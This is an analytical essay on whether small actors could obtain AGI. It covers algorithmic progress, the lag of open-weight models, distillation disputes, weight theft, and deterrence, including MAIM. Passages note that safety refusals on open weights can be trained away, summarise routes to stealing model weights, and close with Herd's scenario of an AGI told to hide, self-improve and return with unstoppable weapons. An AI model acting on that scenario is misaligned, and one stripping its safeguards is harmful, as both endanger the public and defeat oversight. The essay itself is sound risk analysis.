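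The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The paper separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a small actor. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper finds the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 per year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on an average that gives more weight to the more reliable lines.

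The individual lines vary widely. The full post gives a yearly fall by a factor of about 2 for one score and about 30,000 for another. In the second case, xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap was so large because Grok 3 was an inefficient model to start the line with, rather than because someone invented a vastly better algorithm that week. A simpler comparison in the post is easier to trust, though it covers only one pair of models. One of Alibaba's Qwen models beat an older and larger one after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

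Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and one large Meta model were responsible for the result. MIRI's author reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still considered the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. They then made similar predictions of how much less computing it would take to match a certain DeepSeek model a year after its release. The author said 20 times less and Shah said about 13.

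Part of the difference between 6 and 60 may depend on whether small actors can use stronger models. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled from others. MIRI kept them in, reasoning that people who are catching up will use whatever strong models already exist. That is reasonable, but it means some of the fast progress comes from borrowing from richer developers, and a small actor without access to a stronger model won't share in that part. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when they put the distilled models back in.

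Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates. Its best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Including chips raises the factor from 10 to 13, which means the million-dollar actor waits 2.7 years. The wait is 7.2 years at the low end of the range and 1.7 years at the high end.

### Whether small training runs benefit

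All of these estimates come from existing models, most of them built at well-funded companies. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments, training small models with old and new methods to measure how much computing each improvement saves. The 2024 study had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding the gains other researchers had reported for methods the team didn't test. Over eleven years, that is about 1.5 times a year.

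Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing progress appears only in large training runs. The biggest improvement of the period was the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that this change cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 for a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and by a factor of 26 for a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to the large runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements together cut the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. They attribute 72% of that reduction, measured logarithmically, to the transformer, while the 2024 study attributed about 20% to it. If they are right, the companies with the most computing power have gained far more from better algorithms than everyone else.

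Epoch AI takes this seriously but points out that the trend is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to runs up to a hundred thousand times larger.

A later experiment with different methods gave nearly the same rate for small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, and better data contributed about three times as much as better recipes. Multiplying by 1.3 for chips gives a g of about 2, so the cost would take almost ten years to fall from a billion dollars to a million. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that small actors will soon be training their own AGI.

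But the small runs in these experiments are much smaller than anything a serious small actor would attempt. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used about 10^23 and cost $4.6 million in 2020, and since chips have improved by 1.3 times a year, that much computing should cost about $1 million in 2026. So an actor with $1 million could use ten thousand times as much computing as Patel and Han did. That is also several times the level at which Gundlach and colleagues find a 3,360-fold saving. This actor would already get most of the transformer's benefit, while someone with a few hundred dollars would not.

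The dependence on scale could still hold back the million-dollar actor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing to use them and everyone else's capabilities stop improving. Suppose AGI depends on methods that work only above 10^26 operations, about the size of today's largest runs. A small actor could then know how to build AGI but still have to wait for chips to get a thousand times cheaper. With chips getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, that would take 26 years.

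However, the lower values of g look more realistic than 16 or 60 for someone working from public methods, because much technical progress has not been common knowledge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the computing needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. Improvements that all developers shared reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.5, and some developers needed up to 61 times more computing than others for the same capability. At g = 6, a small actor who is 61 times less efficient than the first developer has to wait another 2.3 years.

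### Costs outside the training run

The formula covers one successful training run, but a developer has other costs, some of which don't fall by a factor of 6 every year. Suppose a group has $1 million but needs $900,000 of it for staff and data. That leaves $100,000 for training, so the group has to wait another 1.3 years at g = 6. If staff and data cost $2 million, it can't build AGI at any value of g.

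Experiments are probably the largest of these costs for the first developer. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most important algorithmic advances took a great deal of computing to develop and test. Someone who copies a finished method doesn't have to pay for the failures that led to it, but they have to find out what the method is. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Outsiders would need to recruit one of those employees or repeat part of the research.

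Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks that models practise on after pretraining. A small actor can download large collections of text for free, as Patel and Han did, but developers don't give away the expensive data as readily. Distillation is a cheap substitute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. But someone else must first build the larger model, so distillation is partly a way of obtaining another developer's AI.

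Large developers also have an advantage in staff and chips. The salaries of even a few skilled engineers would use up much of a million-dollar budget. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they probably pay less for computing than customers who rent it.

Running an AGI also takes computing. Recent models reach their best scores by working through a problem at length, which uses computing every time someone runs them. MIRI counts those scores but not the computing needed to reach them. MIRI replies that this computing costs little compared with what many bad actors can afford, and mentions an experiment in which each working cyberattack cost about $24 to produce. That is a fair answer for a single attack, but it is less convincing for someone who wants the equivalent of a thousand researchers working for a year.

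With these costs included, "within years" still seems right for an organised group with several million dollars and some expertise, but it could mean three years or more than ten. The claim is much weaker for an individual with $10,000, who would need a high g and someone else to provide the method and the data. If individuals get AGI soon after the first developer does, they will more likely have obtained a copy of that developer's system than built their own.

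### When AI does the research

So far g has been a constant, but the first AGI could change it. A laboratory could run many copies of an AGI to do AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this could quickly reduce the computing needed for a given capability, because better algorithms come mostly from intellectual work and can be used immediately in the next training run.

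It is uncertain how much automated researchers would speed up progress. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, suspects that a shortage of computing will hold them back, since many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones. He still puts about a 15% chance on something like a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to $10,000. Better data might be easier to automate than better algorithms. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training on different collections and comparing the results. A shortage of data could also slow progress, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the shortage wouldn't stop it.

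Faster research doesn't automatically make AGI cheaper for small actors. If a laboratory's AGIs find a way to train the next one for a hundredth of the cost and the laboratory keeps the method secret, only its own costs fall. Pilz and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, where automated researchers could extend the lead of whoever already has the best models. If the method leaks, the million-dollar actor needs only another tenfold fall in cost, and at g = 6 the wait drops from 3.9 years to 1.3. A method that fits in a document would be even easier to smuggle out of the laboratory than a model's weights.

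Kembery calls a related possibility the "slipstream effect", in which larger frontier models do the research that makes small models more dangerous. Small actors could also use AI to do research themselves once they can rent or download good models, but they would have few chips for the experiments.

How quickly the cost falls also depends on the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an AI told to improve itself with a fixed amount of computing power might learn to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The same could happen if the whole field faced a long-term shortage of computing power. A government that capped the size of training runs to slow the largest developers would therefore give them a reason to work on the methods that small actors need.

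## How small actors get models that others have trained

Someone who can't afford to train an AGI may still get one that a richer developer has trained, and needs only one of three routes to do so. The developer might publish the weights, someone might distil the model by training another one on its answers, or a thief might copy the weights.

### Published weights

Anyone who downloads published weights gets the whole model for free, and its refusals offer little protection. People who hold the weights can often train the refusals away easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

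The drawback of open models for a small actor is that the best ones trail the best closed models. Epoch AI has measured the gap on a general capability index. Barry measured it for computer security on Epoch's behalf in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI ran its own security tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a blog post of 3 December by Raschka (2026), is the newest general comparison.

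| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
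| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models are Chinese. Ergo is the strongest American open model on Raschka's list.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is an average over the first five months of 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. This test is generous to open models. Scores are uncertain, so the researchers re-estimated them many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the estimates. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

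Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after an Anthropic model had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes the weights of a better model. The lag on release day is therefore the shortest that small actors face.

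It isn't clear that the gap is closing. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. AISI found a narrower gap on cyber tasks than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate, from different tests, is at the upper end of AISI's new range. Still, by all of these measurements, the best open models are less than a year behind.

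A leading open model can be too large to run at home, even for someone who has its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, they would need 1.4 terabytes, nearly sixty times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A small group could rent the machines, though, and using large open models is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

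### What fits on one graphics card

An individual who doesn't want to depend on anyone, even a company that rents out servers, has to make do with a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch's researchers estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance "within a year or less".

Muse Glimmer, which Meta launched on the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, is an example of what such a person can get. Sunnetci (2026) reports that it can carry out multi-step tasks offline. It has about 30 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the technical description that accompanies the download, says that Meta distilled the model from its larger closed model, Muse Spark. Meta then compressed the weights to 17 gigabytes to fit a 24-gigabyte card, and reports that this lowered the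 model's performance by only about 1%, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

Meta also says that Muse Glimmer is "generally less capable than Muse Spark", which it had released four months earlier. Muse Glimmer scored 94.7% on a mathematics competition but only 23.5% on a test of resolving banking requests. In its assessment of chemical and biological risk, Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3 on tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Kimi K3 scored 7 to 17 percentage points higher on three of them. So a person with one card is worse off than a group that can rent a few dozen, and the diffusion lag for individuals is longer than the figures in the table suggest.

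It is harder to say whether an AGI would reach a home computer within a year. Distillation and compression have worked well on models that are not AGI, but there may be a limit to how much ability fits into 17 gigabytes. A small model can look up facts instead of storing them, so its size may limit its knowledge less than its ability to keep a long project on track. The banking score is slight evidence that small models are weak at this, although large models also have difficulty with such tests.

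### Benchmarks and real work

Open models may lag further behind closed ones in real work than on benchmarks. Anyone can train a model on questions like those in a public test, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open models do this more than their closed rivals. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some companies that host open models for the private tests may run degraded versions, which could explain part of that difference.

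Open models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On AISI's simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

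The comparisons also all use closed models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the laboratories are further ahead than their products suggest.

Open models may, however, have improved faster in practical use than the overall lags show. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. That test is still a benchmark, but it covers the kind of work that people pay for.

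If the true gap is twice what public benchmarks show, Epoch's estimate rises from four months to eight, and its stricter estimate from six months to a year. Premise 2 would still hold in either case, because its timeframe is "within years". A longer lag would mainly give defenders more time to prepare.

A better reason to doubt this route is that it depends on a few companies spending large sums on training and then giving the models away. The lags are short because they do this. If they decided that an AGI was too dangerous or too valuable to publish, small actors would be left with the last model anyone had released.

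### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation doesn't require the developer to publish anything. The distiller needs many of the strong model's answers, and buying ordinary access may be enough to collect them. Meta distilled its own model to make Muse Glimmer, but outsiders can also distill a model against its developer's wishes.

The distiller's new model imitates the original on the kinds of request the distiller sent it, but perhaps not on others. An April 2026 cable from the US State Department, quoted in Reuters' *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, said that models made by unauthorised distillation appear comparable on some benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". The State Department has an interest in playing down Chinese models, but the claim is plausible, because the new model has to learn anything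 the distiller didn't ask about from another source.

The most prominent accusation of this kind concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. Axios reported that developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model. He claimed that the company had built an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models" (Quartz, 2026) and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

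China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation. The ministry's two claims are compatible, since a company can distil its own models, as Meta did, but the fact that distillation is common doesn't help to establish what Moonshot did.

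Some researchers doubt that distilling Fable could explain Kimi K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought it would be almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The dates support him. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 also only matched a closed model from 95 days before Kimi K3's weights came out, and so from before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot could therefore have reached that level without Fable, though this doesn't prove that it did. It could also have distilled older models over a longer period. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distillation in February.

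Kimi K3's uneven abilities are consistent with distillation but don't establish it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, although it beat GLM-5.2. A distiller who had asked mostly about ordinary programming would get a model like that, but so would a company that trained its model without distillation and spent less than its rivals on computer security. CAISI, the American testing body, had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber tasks at release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

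The dispute matters here because Moonshot, though not a small actor itself, publishes its weights for anyone to download. If it depends on distilling American models, American laboratories could lengthen the lag for everyone by detecting and blocking the requests. Otherwise, blocking them would achieve much less. Kratsios's charge about the servers, if true, suggests that distillation wasn't enough without a lot of advanced hardware.

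A small actor could also distil a model directly, starting from open weights and training them further on answers from a closed model. That needs far less computing than training one from scratch. The result would probably be good at the subjects the actor had paid to ask about, which may be all that someone planning an attack wants. But this works only if the closed model answers, and a company that sees thousands of requests about pathogens has a chance to refuse them and close the account.

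### Theft

A thief who copies a laboratory's model weights gets the same model the laboratory has, with no lag in capability. The laboratory may never have meant to release that model. The thief still needs enough hardware to run it, and doesn't get the laboratory's staff, chips or next model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, including breaking into the network and bribing employees. It defines five levels of security according to the attacker each should be able to stop. The lowest level should stop amateurs, the middle level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the highest should stop even the most capable states when stealing the weights is a top priority for them.

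This ranking suggests that most small actors won't steal a well-defended laboratory's weights themselves. A spy agency might succeed, but a hobbyist has little chance. An employee, however, is also a small actor and can already get past some of the defences. The size of the weights gives some protection against copying over a network, because a laboratory can limit how much data leaves its servers. It gives less protection against an insider, who could carry 1.4 terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive.

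Small actors could also get a model that someone else has stolen. A state would probably keep a stolen AGI to itself, but a criminal gang might sell copies, and someone who believes strongly in openness might post the weights online. The developer would then find the model as hard to recall as if it had published the weights itself. RAND describes open models as already "widely distributed and largely uncontrolled".

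Through publication and distillation, small actors usually get a capability some months after its first developer. A single theft soon after training could remove that lag, and nobody can infer from the lags of the past three years how likely such a theft is.

### Using a model and improving it

Scott Alexander, whose parable of the household atom bomb criticized OpenAI's plan to be open, now describes himself as neutral about open weights. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that the early critics assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could be "their own frontier lab". They didn't yet know how much progress would depend on computing power. He writes that people with open weights can now use a model but can't improve it. He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones and expects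 the lag to continue. If the closed models are aligned, they would have that long to warn people and help them prepare for dangerous open ones.

Alexander is right if "improve" means making a generally better model. People can already train open-weight models further to make them better at one subject, or connect them to better software tools. But turning Kimi K3 into a model that outperforms Anthropic's next one would take many experiments and another expensive training run.

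That could change once models can do AI research themselves. If someone publishes a model that does AI research as well as a skilled human, a group with no expertise would have researchers. But automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. If the group has 100 chips and a laboratory has a million of the same kind, the laboratory has 10,000 times as much computing power for both. The group might improve its model, but the laboratory would almost certainly improve its own faster.

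Automated research could make the same lag a bigger advantage for the laboratories. If automation made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. This would support Zuckerberg's claim that defenders can stay stronger than attackers, provided that the laboratories use their lead for defence and nobody steals the new models.

Small holders can pool their results, an advantage that the comparison of 100 chips with a million leaves out. If a hobbyist finds a better way to train an open model and publishes it, everyone else can use it. Large training runs are difficult to spread over home computers with slow connections, but thousands of people can each run a small experiment. How much this would help depends on how many useful discoveries come from small experiments. There is evidence that many methods work well only at large scale,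 which suggests that laboratories would keep most of their advantage.

So Alexander's limit probably still holds for small actors compared with a frontier laboratory. That matters a great deal if the worry is that a small actor will overtake everyone else and take over the world. It matters much less for premise 4, because a person who wants to release a pathogen doesn't have to be ahead of Anthropic. He can use a published model without improving it, or wait for the next one if current models aren't good enough to help him.

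## Deterrence when many actors hold AGI

Someone who has downloaded a dangerous model may still decide not to use it because he is afraid of prison. Fear of punishment prevents a great many crimes, so the argument about small actors has to explain why it would stop being enough. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from an attack. With probability p, the authorities identify and punish him, and he loses L. The threat of punishment deters him if

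p × L > G

Suppose a blackmailer expects to make $1 million by shutting down a hospital's computers, and prison would be as bad for him as losing $5 million. He will hold back if he thinks the police have more than a 20% chance of catching him. The hospital can also lower his expected gain by fixing security flaws in its computers, so that the attack will probably fail. Deterrence theorists call this denial, as opposed to punishment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND adds reassurance and rewards, which make an attacker more content to leave things as they are.

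A state can lose so much that even a small chance of retaliation deters it. If a government stands to lose a thousand times what it could gain, a 1-in-500 chance should be enough. An individual can lose only his money, his freedom, his life and the welfare of people he cares about, so his potential loss is capped.

Hiding makes p smaller. Suppose the blackmailer works under a false name on rented servers, and the police now have a 2% chance of catching him. To deter him, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing more than $50 million. No court can pass a sentence ten times worse than the one he already faced, so the only practical answer is to get better at finding him.

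For a person ready to die, L is close to zero, so even certain identification wouldn't deter him. If he wants to be remembered as a martyr, he hopes to be identified. The authorities could threaten his family or his cause, but decent governments don't punish relatives, and some attackers have neither a family nor a cause. The remaining option is denial, which means preventing the attack from succeeding.

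An attacker whom nobody can name creates a different problem, because an angry victim may punish someone else. Let q be the probability that the victim punishes a particular suspect who did nothing. That suspect faces a risk of punishment even if he behaves, so the threat deters him only if

(p − q) × L > G

Each new holder of AGI adds a suspect when an attack occurs. If ten groups could have carried out the attack and the victim picks one at random to punish, the guilty group and each innocent group have the same 10% chance of being punished. The threat then deters nobody, however severe the punishment is.

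Kreps and colleagues include a chapter by the political scientist James Fearon, who expects terrorism from individuals, non-state groups and "groups ambiguously connected with states". When only two governments can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the victim has at most two suspects. If 10,000 small groups can do it as well, either government can attack and blame one of them. The spread of AGI to small actors could therefore weaken deterrence between states, even if no small actor ever attacks.

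Still, most people who hold AGI will have far more to lose than to gain from committing a crime. Threats against small actors are also easier to believe than threats against states, because the police can arrest a cult without risking a nuclear war. Deterrence will probably keep working against most small actors, but whether that is enough depends on how much damage the exceptions can do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

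*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers. The proposal concerns superintelligence and is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

Under MAIM, each great power, chiefly the United States and China, threatens to sabotage any rival's AI project that seems likely to give that rival permanent dominance. They would start with covert operations that spoil a training run. If those failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

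Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default because they expect states to behave this way without any treaty. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. The targets are also exposed, since a leading data centre contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off too much heat to be easily put underground. The proposal itself is a set of measures to make the default less dangerous, such as inspections and talks about what would provoke sabotage.

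Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage therefore works even if nobody knows who did it. However, the saboteur still has to know where the dangerous project is.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM's threat of sabotage for states, not terrorists. They describe rogue actors as "less predictable" than states and say that MAIM depends on actors being rational, so for rogue actors they rely on nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of their hands. The threat is also impractical against a group that has downloaded a model, because the group has no giant data centre to attack and may never do the kind of AI development that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

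MAIM could still protect people from small actors indirectly. If no state or firm dares to finish a superintelligence, nobody can steal or publish one. But the threat of sabotage applies only to projects that might upset the balance between great powers. Less capable AGI could spread without provoking sabotage, and it might be enough for a small actor to do serious harm.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. The side making a threat must draw a line that the other side can't avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden act, make clear where that line is, and be able to see when it is crossed. It must also have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened cost must exceed the gain, and the other side must care about costs and benefits. MIRI applies these conditions to the United States and China. Against a hidden group, it is harder to see the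 line crossed and to have the means to respond, since nobody can punish a group they can't find. The condition about costs fails for a suicidal attacker. Only the will to punish is easier to find than it is between two nuclear powers.

### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

Published criticism of MAIM is mostly about states, but it also applies to small actors. If rivals as large as the United States and China can't deter each other this way, deterrence is even less likely to work among more parties that are harder to detect.

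Rivals may not see each other's progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM focuses too much on chips, computing power and data centres, when a better algorithm might matter just as much. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid. A government could also attack first because it believes its rival fears it and is about to attack.

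Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. That is fair, but it doesn't show that states could see well enough before inspections began. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they don't know when to carry out the threat.

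Another doubt is about the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this red line leaves very little time to react, and that a laboratory could hand over its research to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify sabotage.

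Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if its jets never faced any response. These are good replies for governments that can spend years discussing what they will tolerate, but they are much less helpful for deterring 10,000 groups that have no diplomats.

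Critics also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, or that carrying it out would achieve enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats objections he had made with two RAND colleagues. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, he argues, and preparing for such strikes could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The RAND critics also pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to give up.

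MIRI expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. The MIRI author knew of no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

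Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it pressed on anyway, everyone would know what it intended. This claim is more modest than the name suggests, but easier to believe.

Mazarr's objection to the basic design seems harder to answer. He says that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires constant readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a plan for sabotage should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. They are right that sabotage differs from retaliation, and an attack on a remote data centre might kill very few people. But the prospect of few deaths also makes the attack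 more tempting, and the other side may not consider it minor.

Delaney puts the chance that Chinese sabotage would make the United States back down at about 25%, the product of three estimates. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would resort to sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one person's guesses, but Delaney takes this kind of deterrence seriously and still thinks it probably won't work.

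### Nuclear weapons and the limits of retaliation

Fearon thinks the fear behind MAIM is exaggerated. He doubts that even superintelligence, which he counts as AGI, would let one nuclear state safely conquer another. A government could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If its rival built a perfect missile defence, the government could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

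Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. His comparison is meant for states, which all have a limit to the risk they will accept. Someone who is willing to die and to let everyone else die with him has no such limit, so it is a bad idea to let him have the means to threaten everyone.

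Fearon expects the most worrying effects of AGI on national security to come from individuals and groups that get access to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and from campaigns that destroy social trust. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, such as someone using AI to invent a lethal pathogen, and thinks few of the deliberate attacks might come from other great powers. Fearon and Mazarr reject much of the reasoning behind MAIM but, like its inventors, don't expect the threat of retaliation to solve the problem of small actors.

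Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to concentrate on making society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to restricting the pace of AI. A more secure power grid helps against an enemy state, a lone hacker or an escaped AI, and its operators don't need to know which is attacking. But resilience relies on defence, so it works only if defence can be made strong enough.

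### Herd's many-player game

Deterrence can fail even if an attacker is neither suicidal nor anonymous, because his attack may leave nobody able to punish him. Seth Herd describes a game with many players in which whoever strikes first probably wins. The players' AGIs can do the research that produces more capable AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Sooner or later in this game, an owner tells his AGI to hide, build automated factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent and return with weapons that nobody can stop.

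Herd compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with N players. In the usual two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. When they play many times, each can punish a betrayal in the next round, but if the first betrayal decides everything, there is no next round in which to punish it.

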